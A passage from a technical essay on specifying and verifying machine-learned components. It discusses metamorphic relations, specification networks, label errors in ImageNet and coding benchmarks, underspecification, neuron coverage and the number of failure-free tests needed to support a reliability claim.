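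Lastly, people may not know the rule that connects the input with the answer. This is probably the most common reason for training a model. It rules out a specification in terms of pixels, but hardly affects a specification in terms of the world. "Return yes if and only if the patient has cancer" is fairly precise, and a hospital can often find out by other means whether a particular patient has cancer. Someone can write that specification without knowing which shadows on a scan matter, just as someone can define a sorted list without knowing how to sort one.

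### The model as a specification

Kästner responds more radically to the lack of written rules, by treating the trained model itself as "a specification derived from data". He compares machine learning to requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a customer needs and writing it down as a specification. A training program generalises from data as a requirements engineer generalises from interviews. On this view, little remains to verify, because turning the model into running code is mostly automatic. The important question is whether the model fits the problem, which is a question of validation.

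Kästner's example from ordinary software is a function that returns the date after a given date in the Gregorian calendar. If the customer needed the Hebrew calendar, the function is correct but useless because the specification is wrong. Similarly, a detector that often misses people seen from the side would be a poor specification of pedestrians rather than a faulty implementation of a good one. Kästner therefore advises engineers not to speak of "model bugs" or of a model's correctness.

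This seems right about where the effort is needed. But if the weights are the specification, every detector meets its specification, including one that recognises bears by the snow behind them. Premise 1 requires a specification that is independent of the artefact, so the weights can't serve as one. Trained models also differ from requirements in an important way. As Kästner concedes, people find it hard to read a trained model and judge whether it fits. A customer who reads the word "Gregorian" can object to it, but nobody can spot the snow rule by reading millions of weights.

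Kästner also compares learned models to Newton's laws, which are useful even though they are wrong at very high speeds. Physicists can rely on Newton's laws because they know roughly where the laws fail. For a pedestrian detector, engineers have lists of observed weaknesses but no theory that predicts where else it will fail.

He does not claim that ordinary software is much better specified. Complete formal specifications are rare, and programmers routinely work with vague specifications or none. Lacking a complete specification therefore does not by itself distinguish learned mappings from most of the code in use, and it is more useful to ask how much of the task people can specify.

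### Tasks with a complete reference

For some tasks they can specify all of it. Suppose someone trains a network f to compute the next date, perhaps as an exercise. With D for the calendar rule, the specification is

f(x) = D(x) for every valid date x in a stated period.

A computer can compare the two on all 146,097 dates in a 400-year period. If they always agree, no error remains except the one about the Hebrew calendar, and the specification contains no learned part.

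Aircraft collision avoidance is a more practical case. Engineers have computed large tables that give a recommended manoeuvre for each combination of the two aircraft's relative position, speeds and headings, and have trained networks as compact replacements. The specification requires the network f to match the table T, with f(x) = T(x) for every entry x. A network that meets this specification can still be wrong between entries, where the specification doesn't apply. It also reproduces any mistake in the table, which relies on assumptions about how pilots and aircraft behave, and it depends on sensors to supply the right x. The spoiler rule needed similar assumptions, and the specification is again independent of anything learned.

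Such tasks show that premise 2 is not true of all networks, though they may remain a minority. In *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues expect conventional programming to be more cost-effective for tasks that are easy to specify. If they are right, engineers will mostly use networks for tasks that are hard to specify.

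### Conditions that any right answer must meet

Albarghouthi responds to the lack of a definition by stating some properties that a correct mapping would have. In collision avoidance, for example, the network should turn its own aircraft right if another approaches from the left. A network with this property may still turn the wrong way when the other aircraft comes from the right.

Other properties come from physics. Albarghouthi imagines a network that tracks Ronaldo on a football pitch and places him on the right in one frame of video and on the left in the next. If no player runs faster than 10 metres per second and the camera takes 25 frames per second, he can move at most 0.4 metres between frames. With p(t) for the position that the network reports in frame t, the condition is

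|p(t+1) − p(t)| ≤ 0.4 metres.

This requirement does not depend on any learned part, and a program can check it without knowing where Ronaldo is. But a tracker can meet it while always placing him five metres too far to the left, or while following a different player for the whole match.

Such conditions can be valuable even though they leave much unspecified. A road user does not change into another kind of object and back within five seconds. A check that an object's class stays constant would have flagged the changing labels in Tempe without needing the correct label. It would not have shown which labels were wrong, and it would have missed a system that kept giving the same wrong label.

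Testers call whatever decides whether an output is correct a "test oracle", and the lack of one the oracle problem. For learned mappings the oracle is usually a person who labels each example, at some expense. *Metamorphic relations* partly avoid this by comparing the outputs for two related inputs. Kästner gives the general form, which with T for a change to the input and h for the expected change to the output is

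f(T(x)) = h(f(x)) for every x.

Some tests of a model don't need labels. For example, a cancer model should give the same answer when someone slightly crops the scan, so T is cropping and h leaves the answer unchanged. A model that classifies sentences as positive (1) or negative (0) should reverse its answer when someone changes "A is B" to "A is not B", so h swaps 0 and 1.

However, the two relations don't distinguish a model that is always right from one that is always wrong. Suppose a sentence classifier f satisfies the negation relation, and let f′ always give the opposite answer, so that f′(x) = 1 − f(x). When "not" is added, f changes its answer, so f′ does too, and f′ also satisfies the relation. Likewise, if f satisfies a relation that requires the answer to stay the same, so does f′. If f is always right, f′ is always wrong and passes all the same tests. A few labelled examples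 would expose f′, but subtler errors can still go undetected because the relations constrain only how answers are connected.

Relations can also be false. Kästner includes the requirement that a cancer model never change its answer when a single pixel changes, whatever the image. If a model met this requirement for every possible input, a scan that shows a tumour could be turned into a healthy scan one pixel at a time without the answer changing. The same is true of any two scans, so the model would have to ignore its input and give every scan the same answer. *Safety*, another chapter of Kästner's book, notes that no nontrivial model is fully robust, because some inputs always lie near the boundary between two answers. The relation is sensible only for realistic scans that are not borderline, and specifying which scans those are is about as hard as the original problem.

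Engineers can also write such conditions too late, after the model has been trained. Kästner says that developers often find the behaviours to test by looking at a model's mistakes and guessing what it has failed to learn. This is a reasonable way to debug, but a list of past mistakes depends on the model being tested and is likely to omit mistakes that nobody has seen.

### People as the reference

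Another way round the missing definition is to require a model to recognise whatever people can recognise. Hu and colleagues put the idea in the title of a 2022 paper, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. A requirement of this kind might run as follows. Take a photograph x of a scene that contains a pedestrian, and let T add fog, blur or darkness to it. Then

if at least 90% of a panel see the pedestrian in T(x), f(T(x)) = "pedestrian".

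This captures something that pixel distances miss, because a small change to an image can hide a person and a large one can leave them in plain view. The public might also accept it as a standard. But a model can meet the standard and still miss anyone the panel misses, such as a man in dark clothes on an unlit road. An automated car might be expected to do better than a human driver in exactly that case.

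The requirement can only be evaluated for a new image by showing the image to people, so it isn't a written rule, even though it contains no trained network. Engineers can check it on a finite collection of images, or they can replace the panel with a formula for how visible an object remains, but the formula has its own errors. The panel is also not fully independent of the model, because people drew the boxes in the training set. Where people make systematic visual errors, the labels, the model and the panel may all share them.

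A looser version requires only that the model miss no more pedestrians than an attentive driver would. This is easier to measure, but a model could meet the requirement and still miss people any driver would have seen, as long as it detected enough people an attentive driver would have missed.

### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues keep the logical rule about stop signs and hand the undefined part to another network. They train a "specification network", which we can call r, to output "yes" when an image contains a stop sign. The requirement on the car's network f becomes

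if r(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Both sides of the rule are now statements about networks, so a tool can in principle check it for every input vector, including images nobody has collected. A prototype checked rules of this kind for networks trained on German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

If f complies with the rule, it can miss only stop signs that r also misses. When an image contains a stop sign and f does not decelerate, r cannot have output "yes", so r missed the sign too. If r misses 2% of signs, then f misses at most 2%. But if r fails on signs half covered in snow, the rule allows f to fail on all of them. The rule also puts no limit on false alarms, since a car that always decelerates complies.

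So the method can only give people as much confidence in f as they already have in r. That could still be useful if r is a large network that experts have examined for years and f is a small one that has to run in a car. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. They also advise training r on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, to avoid systematic errors. This makes shared errors less likely, but the specification is still learned from data, even if it is independent of f. If both sets of photographs came from the same sunny country, for example, neither network might have learned to recognise snow.

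Specification networks may also help with the one-pixel problem. A network trained to recognise realistic images could restrict a rule to those images, so that a verifier would stop reporting failures on meaningless patterns of pixels. Which images count as realistic would then depend on what that network had learned.

### Specifications from data and from language models

Writing specifications by hand is slow, and some researchers have tried to automate it. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, derive them from labelled data. They are concerned with networks inside computer systems, such as one that chooses the resolution of a video stream from the state of the connection. A hand-written rule for such a network says that if video arrives faster than it plays, the network should eventually stop choosing the lowest resolution. AutoSpec produces rules of the form

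if every input number lies within a stated range, the output lies within a stated range.

It fits a decision tree, which splits the data repeatedly at thresholds such as "download speed above 3" until the examples in each group have similar labels. Each group becomes a rule, and the labels in the group determine which outputs the rule permits. These rules scored up to 53% higher than hand-written ones on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage.

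Jin and colleagues also guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, that a rule's true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy on N examples minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this subtracts about 0.55 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 97% gives a guaranteed accuracy of about 96.45%.

This certificate is weaker than it looks, because the measured error is the number of examples that break the rule divided by all N examples, including those the rule doesn't apply to. Suppose a rule covers 100 of the 50,000 examples and is wrong about every one. Its measured error is 100/50,000, or 0.2%, and the formula certifies an accuracy of more than 99%. AutoSpec would be unlikely to produce such a rule, since it takes the permitted outputs from the labels, but the certificate would not expose it. The inequality behind the formula also assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone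 looked at the data, but Jin and colleagues define the measured error on the same data that generated the rules.

A network that follows every mined rule can still be wrong where the labels were wrong, where the data had no examples, or within any range the rules permit. The rules are easier to read than weights, but a decision tree is also a learned mapping. Ranges also suit download speeds better than images, because a range of brightness for each pixel doesn't describe anything a person would recognise as a pedestrian.

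More recently, researchers have asked foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, to propose specifications from regulations, manuals and accident reports. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe TARGET, a tool that uses such a model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language. It checks the result against the grammar of that language and then builds driving scenarios for a simulator. A rule about traffic lights might come out as

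if the light is red and the car is behind the line at time t, the car is behind the line at time t + 1.

Zheng and colleagues insist that such a proposal is a hypothesis and that the model that wrote it should not be relied on to judge whether it is correct. They want independent checks that each rule is well formed and satisfiable, can be traced to a requirement, and agrees with the system's observed behaviour. These checks catch many mistakes, but a rule can pass the formal ones and still misstate the law, and none of them can supply a rule that the model failed to propose. Discarding rules because they disagree with observed behaviour is risky, since the rules that a faulty system breaks are the ones worth keeping. But if a person checks each rule against the regulation and approves it, the specification no longer depends on the model that drafted it.

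The red-light rule is short and clear because it concerns lights, lines and cars. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing specifications over an explicit description of the scene like this, instead of over pixels. But a learned component has to produce that description from the camera image. If the description shows a green light when the light is red, the path-planning software can send the car through the junction without breaking the rule as applied to the description.

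## Whether data can take the place of a specification

Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian in pixels can still collect pictures of pedestrians. Premise 3 of the argument against verification is that no such collection can replace a written specification. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, three engineers at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, make the most direct proposal to the contrary in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019). They suggest treating the test data as a model's requirements specification and the training data as its design specification.

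### Test data as the requirement

In conventional engineering, a requirements specification states what a component must achieve, and a design specification states how it will do so. Nobody can design millions of weights by hand, but engineers can choose the training examples, which shape the weights. Kuwajima and colleagues want the customer and the developer to agree on the test data before development starts. Developers usually gather one dataset and split it into training and test data, so the two sets resemble each other but may not resemble real road conditions.

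Their example is a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles. It fixes how much of the test data comes from each condition and how often the model must be right there:

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians recognised | Vehicles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

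The separate targets are useful because a model could meet a single overall target while failing badly in one condition. If pedestrians are spread over the conditions in the same proportions as the images, the separate targets amount to recognising 88% of pedestrians overall. A model that recognised 95% of them in the first three conditions and only 25% on rainy nights would also reach 88%.

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives the idea a general form. An "evaluation-led specification" has an evaluation set E, a list of measures q₁, q₂ and so on, and a threshold τ for each measure. If higher is better on every measure, a model f passes when

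qⱼ(f, E) ≥ τⱼ for every j.

This satisfies premise 1, as long as somebody fixes E and the thresholds independently of the model. Verifying a model against it is easy, since one only has to run the model on E and count. So data can be a specification in the formal sense. But a model that passes would do what people want only if the recorded answers are right, the examples cover the operational domain, and passing them rules out unacceptable behaviour elsewhere.

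### Wrong answers in the data

A recorded answer can be wrong because an instrument measured inaccurately. If engineers take the true distance to a pedestrian from a laser scanner accurate to 5 centimetres, they can't use its records to show that a camera-based model is accurate to 2 centimetres. An answer can also be wrong because an annotator made a labelling mistake, even though the instrument worked. Sometimes people disagree about the right answer even though nobody has made a mistake.

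ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains examples of both labelling errors and disagreement. Researchers have long used its 50,000 validation images as a test set, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled them all in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. A snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper turned out to be a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical, when the annotators traced the picture to a biologist in Utah. But they also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face, and researching the photographs can't settle those questions.

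Taking the majority answer of several annotators reduces random errors but leaves the annotators' systematic biases in place, as Volkov and colleagues note. If five people each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently, their majority is wrong on about 0.9%. But five people who have never heard of a sidewinder may all accept "viper".

In 2021 researchers still commonly assumed that test labels were correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag examples whose labels looked unlikely, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each, along with the label the model suggested. They counted the given label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of these examples had label errors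 by this measure. The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of doodles.

Crowd workers confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet, or about 6%, but they had only looked at flagged images. Experts found problems with 16% of a sample of the unflagged images, which would put the total near 20%. In more than half of those problem cases, two labels were valid, so the 20% includes many images whose labels were not plainly wrong.

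After years of checking, the newer audits still leave the error rate of one of the field's most studied test sets uncertain by several percentage points. Volkov and colleagues put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares their work with an earlier relabelling by another group. It finds that the original label is wrong for 11.1% of images according to one and 15.7% according to the other, and that the two agree on whether the label is right for only 86% of images.

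Agreeing on the test data at the start of a project is also difficult, because people may discover part of the specification only by labelling. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, from an earlier analysis of ImageNet's problems, but new borderline cases kept turning up, and they had to revise class definitions while the annotators were already at work. At first, for instance, they asked for every visible object, and then found that the labels depended on how hard each annotator had looked.

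### How label errors distort a score

Suppose a task has two possible answers. A fraction η of the test labels is wrong, the model's true error rate is e, and its errors are independent of the labelling errors. The test marks the model wrong when it errs on a correctly labelled example, and also when it is right on a wrongly labelled one. The measured error rate m is therefore

m = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η.

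If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model has a measured error of 1%, and a model with a true error rate of 0.1% has a measured error of about 1.1%. A model that repeats the annotators' mistakes on the wrongly labelled examples and is right everywhere else has a measured error of zero. This is the best score of the three, although the model's true error rate is 1%, ten times that of the second model.

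If the errors are independent, engineers can solve the equation for e. But to distinguish an e of 0.1% from zero, they would need to know η to much better than a tenth of a percentage point, and no one has come close to that precision for ImageNet.

Independence is also doubtful, because a model can learn systematic labelling mistakes. If annotators regularly label sidewinders as vipers, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and will match their mistake on test photographs it has never seen. Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 image classifiers. On the ImageNet images whose labels they had corrected, NASNet agreed best with the old labels but ranked 29th by the new ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

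Some of this reversal follows from the scoring, because no single answer can match both the old label and the new one. But it also shows that some models reproduce the wrong labels more often than others do. The comparison by Volkov and colleagues is consistent with this. EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, was right on 91% of images overall, compared with 78% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. On single-class images whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 was right on 36% and GPT-5.4 on 46%.

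Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels, a few per cent of which were wrong, barely changed the order of the models on the full test set. That is somewhat reassuring for a researcher choosing between two models, but less useful to an engineer who has to show that one model misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000.

Mistakes that a model has learned are also hard to find automatically. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark of scanned documents that non-specialists had labeled by category after the fact. Human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. The automatic method that Northcutt and colleagues had used put the error rate at only 2 to 6% and caught at most 23% of the wrong labels. It flags labels that a trained model rates as unlikely, but here the model had learned the original annotators' convention and rated labels that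 followed it as likely. The human review took seven annotators about two years.

### Answer keys for language models

Benchmarks may contain errors even when a computer checks the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and hidden tests decide whether a model's solution works. The name includes "Verified" because people had screened the tasks. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

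In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. It had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of all tasks, had tests that reject working solutions. If those tests rejected her solutions, a programmer who solved every task correctly would score no more than 84%. The research institute Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its web page *SWE-bench Verified*.

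OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks came from real projects, and the broken ones were too strict, too vague or misleading. In mathematics, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems, in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of them.

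In a similar case from medicine, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit flagged 279 of 1,047 answers in a test of clinical calculations as likely errors. Some answers were based on the wrong facts from a patient's record or combined the facts incorrectly. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that the makers of newer benchmarks had copied some wrong answers unchanged from older data sets.

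Written specifications also contain mistakes, so none of this shows that data are worse. But a reader can find a mistake in an eight-line specification of sorting by thinking through those lines, whereas each answer in a test set needs its own check, and finding one correct gives little assurance about the next.

### Covering the domain

Even a test set with perfect labels is a poor specification if it leaves out conditions in which the model will be used. Engineers describe coverage with several easily confused terms. A data set is complete if it contains every relevant condition in the operational domain and every relevant combination of conditions. It is representative if each appears about as often as it will in use. It is balanced if it has enough examples of each class and condition to measure the model's performance on them.

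Making a data set representative can conflict with making it balanced. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. A representative set of 10,000 pedestrians then has about ten wheelchair users, too few to estimate reliably how often the model misses them. Adding 500 more improves the balance but makes the set less representative. Engineers can resolve this conflict by measuring each group separately and weighting the results by the groups' real frequencies, provided they know those frequencies and the frequencies don't change.

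Completeness is the harder aim because each added factor multiplies the number of combinations the data must cover. Ten factors, such as weather, time of day, clothing and posture, with five values each, have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A million images, each showing a different combination, would cover about a tenth of them.

Kuwajima and colleagues mention that testers can reduce the burden by covering every combination of a few factors at a time instead of all ten. Taken two at a time, the ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Every image covers 45 of these, so a modest test set can cover them all. But it may miss an error that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as a dark coat at dusk in the rain.

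The calculation also assumes that somebody has chosen the right ten factors. Engineers can start from existing lists, such as the hand-made catalogue of 1,469 risks for computer vision that Kuwajima and colleagues point to. They can measure how completely a test set covers such a list, but the list itself may be incomplete. A test set organised by weather, time of day and type of road could cover every combination of the three and still not contain one person walking a bicycle.

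In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, distinguishes the inputs a model receives in normal operation from those it receives when something else has failed or an attacker has interfered, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. Photographs from working cameras on ordinary streets will contain few examples of such failures or attacks.

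Rare cases seldom turn up by chance, so people search for them. A common method is to keep the examples that existing models get wrong, on the assumption that they are hard. Guo tested this assumption on ImageNet with 66 classifiers. All 66 got the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images wrong. Among those for which relabelling clearly showed whether the original label was right, 61% had a wrong label. By his figures, this method kept roughly a fifth of the wrongly labelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. For the same reason, OpenAI's 59.4%, which comes from tasks that models often failed, is weak evidence about the tasks they passed.

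People can remove many of the label errors in hard test sets, but they have to inspect the images one by one. For ImageNet-A, human annotators selected the clear images from natural photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

### The chest scans

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained models to recognise the disease in chest scans. For comparison, they used a popular existing collection of scans from people without COVID-19. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the scans in this collection came from children, so the models learned to tell adults from children instead of detecting COVID-19.

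The labels may all have been correct. To simplify, suppose that every infected patient in the data was an adult and every uninfected one was a child. The rules "infected if the lungs show the disease" and "infected if adult" would then both score 100%, however the data was split into training and test sets. But in a hospital, the second rule would label every healthy adult as having COVID-19.

The data failed to cover healthy adults, and without them the data fit two very different rules.

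### Many models with the same score

A test set leaves most of a function undetermined. Suppose a model takes the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and returns yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. Suppose also that a test set has the correct output for 1,000 of them, which is far better coverage than anyone has for images. A function can return yes or no for each of the other 24, so 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different functions get a perfect score, and only one of them is correct for every input.

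The problem is somewhat smaller than that count suggests, because training does not pick at random among the functions that fit the data. It tends to produce functions that treat similar inputs alike, which is why learned models work on new examples. The question is whether this tendency narrows the choice enough for data to replace a specification.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google presented evidence that data often doesn't take the place of a specification. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can yield many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in use. They trained image classifiers repeatedly and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, among other things. The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images but differed much more on distorted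 versions, such as pixelated ones. Models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs also differed more on pictures from a type of camera not represented in the training data. The seed would have determined which of these models a hospital received, and no one could have used the test scores to decide which was preferable.

In a later example, Giunchiglia and colleagues used the records of a large British health study to train models that predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within each period from one to ten years. Logically, the risk over five years can't be lower than the risk over three, because anyone who develops the disease within three years has also developed it within five. Two of the four types of model broke this rule at least once for around 20% of patients, and the other two, including the neural networks, for over 99%. Greater accuracy did not ensure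 fewer violations, since the type that was worst at predicting five-year risk broke the rule least often.

The usual scoring method doesn't catch this because it compares each prediction only with what happened to the patient by that date, not with the other predictions. Predictions about traffic were also inconsistent. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe six systems for labelling road scenes and 243 rules about which labels can occur together. At every threshold the researchers chose for accepting a label, at least 89% of the predictions broke a rule. One system labelled a traffic light red and, one frame later, both red and green.

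Such rules, like the limit on Ronaldo's speed, exclude a great many of the functions that fit the data. But they would not have excluded the age rule in the chest scans, because that rule is self-consistent.

### Requirements for the data

The best reply to all these objections is that people can write requirements for a data set, even though they can't write the mapping. For the chest scans, a requirement might be that patients and controls have the same distribution of ages. For a pedestrian detector, it could be that the test data include 500 people walking bicycles at night, that two annotators label each image separately, and that a third resolves any disagreements. An engineer can trace each of these plain-language requirements to a hazard, and an auditor can check whether the data comply.

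This also restores some of the independence that data otherwise lack. Giunchiglia and colleagues want teams to define requirements before they collect any data. The IET warns against the temptation to infer users' needs from whatever data are available. It also suggests that separate teams develop and test a model, so that the model is less likely to pass a test that shares its flaws.

Audits can also be done with relatively few checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports a trial on 30,908 relabelled ImageNet images, of which 8.09% had a wrong label. By selecting images strategically, an auditor could typically estimate that rate to within two percentage points after checking 1,394 images, less than 5% of the set. That is precise enough to reject a data set with many wrong labels, but much too coarse for the model with a true error rate of 0.1%.

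Practice lags behind the idea. The National Academies list as a research gap the need for better tools to specify data requirements and collect data that meets them. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines 50 studies in which practitioners described their work. Practitioners reported that models were hard to test because specifications were lacking, and that data quality was important but hard to manage.

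Teams that do write such requirements can verify their data set in the strict sense. The document is the specification, and an auditor can show that the data set meets it. Applying that result to the world depends on two assumptions, much like W in Zave and Jackson's formula: that the document names every condition that matters, and that a model which does well on compliant data will also do well on the street. Writing the requirements down at least lets other people object to them, as a safety engineer could have objected to the three-knot margin in the A320's spoiler logic. A radiologist who read "controls: children" in a requirements document would have stopped the project.

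But a reader can only object to what the document mentions. Suppose a team had matched the infected patients and healthy controls in the chest scans by age, and an auditor had confirmed it. If the infected patients were scanned lying down because they were too ill to stand, while the controls were scanned standing, a model could have learned to detect posture even though the data met every requirement on the list.

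## What testing can show

Suppose a team builds a test set with correct labels, matched groups and no known gaps, and its model gets every image right. How much the team can conclude about images outside the set depends on how far a result for one input is evidence about others.

### From one input to its neighbours

The A320's spoiler rule uses wheel speed only to check whether it is above 72 knots. All speeds above 72 take the same path through the code, so a test at 90 knots is also evidence about 91 and 120. Testers of ordinary software rely on this when they divide the inputs into classes that the code treats alike, pick an example or two from each, and add values at the edges, such as 72 and 73. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, explain that edge tests are effective because errors are more common there.

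The inference from tested inputs to untested ones can fail. TimSort sorted ordinary lists for years, but the same lines of code crashed on a specially arranged list. Still, someone who reads the code can usually tell which inputs it will handle in the same way and explain why.

A neural network also sorts its inputs into classes, but these classes help a tester much less. Albarghouthi's small network, max(0, 2x + 1), returns zero for every x up to −½ and 2x + 1 for every x above it. Larger networks combine many such steps, called neurons, and a neuron is active when its result is above zero. Inputs that activate the same neurons are processed by the same linear formula. Each neuron is either active or not, so a thousand neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, patterns of activity. A million test images can reach at most a million of them. Even two images with the same pattern can get different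 answers, because the formula can give "pedestrian" for one and "no pedestrian" for the other.

A network can be right about one input and wrong about a nearly identical one. Researchers construct inputs that cause such errors, called adversarial examples, by making small changes to inputs that a network handles correctly. The same weakness affects text. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) mentions a reading-comprehension test on which scores fell from 75% to 36% when researchers inserted sentences designed to mislead.

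Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, suggests checking what happens between examples. For two neighbouring training inputs x₁ and x₂, an engineer would find the largest value of

|f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − αf(x₁) − (1 − α)f(x₂)| for α between 0 and 1.

If this maximum is small, the function stays close to a straight line between the two known outputs. The check suits a controller with a few numerical inputs. It is less useful for images, because the midpoint between two street photographs is a double exposure, which a working camera would not produce. Dietterich also warns that the methods for computing the maximum may not scale.

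### Coverage of code and coverage of neurons

Since nobody can run every input, testers of ordinary software measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, the aviation standard DO-178C requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The spoiler rule has four conditions, which can combine in sixteen ways, but five tests are enough:

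| Left strut compressed | Right strut compressed | Left wheels fast | Right wheels fast | Spoilers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |

The first two rows differ only in the left strut and have different outcomes, so the left strut affects the outcome. Other pairs of rows show this for the other three conditions. If a programmer had written "or" instead of "and" between the struts, the second and third tests would have failed. All five tests would have passed on the aircraft that overran at Warsaw, because MC/DC only checks conditions that are in the code.

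The 2017 paper "DeepXplore" proposed an equivalent for networks called *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. It is a much weaker measure than MC/DC. A single image that activated all ten neurons of a small network would achieve full coverage, although the network could have 1,024 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Marijan and Gotlieb report that testers can easily find tests that achieve full neuron coverage for a network that trivial adversarial examples still fool.

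Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They altered images to make networks err, and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons, to see whether higher coverage improved the tests. The tests with higher coverage exposed fewer errors, looked less natural, and produced predictions more skewed towards particular classes. In the same year Shenao Yan and colleagues found that generating tests to increase coverage exposed fewer defects than following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. Zhou Yang and colleagues repeated that study in 2022 with a larger model and sharper images, and confirmed the result.

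These experiments mostly concern altered images, and they don't rule out a better measure. Marijan and Gotlieb describe one, modelled on MC/DC, that looks at how neurons in one layer affect those in the next, but they say that measures in this family easily lead to a combinatorial explosion. When a condition in the spoiler rule is untested, a tester can find the line and ask why somebody wrote it. No refinement of the measure would make this possible for most inactive neurons, because they usually don't correspond to anything in particular. A test set can also activate every neuron without including anyone in a wheelchair.

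### How many tests without a failure

If the structure of the model doesn't help, testers can treat it as a black box and count. Let p be the probability that the model fails on an input drawn at random from its conditions of use. If n tests are independent, the probability that they all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants to be able to say that p is below some limit, with at most a 5% chance that a model exactly at the limit would have passed. So it needs

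(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

A run of 42 detections without a miss would be enough to support the limit that Borg and colleagues set, which allows at most 7% of nearby pedestrians to be missed. Supporting a limit of one error in 10,000 images takes about 30,000 images without an error. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the same reasoning gives about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years.

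The 95% confidence means that a model that fails on one in 10,000 images would pass the test only one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being good enough, which would also depend on how likely that was before the test.

A test plan can allow for failures if it uses more images. Allowing one failure raises the number needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. Testers must start again after a failure only if somebody then changes the software or if the plan allowed for no failures, although Daniels and Tudor say that they must do so after any failure.

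IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. An annex on software with a history of use applies the same arithmetic to functions that run continuously. In the table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, 95% confidence requires 3 million failure-free hours at SIL 1 and 3 billion at SIL 4. A thousand copies running day and night would reach the first figure in 125 days and the second in 342 years.

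### The same limits for ordinary software

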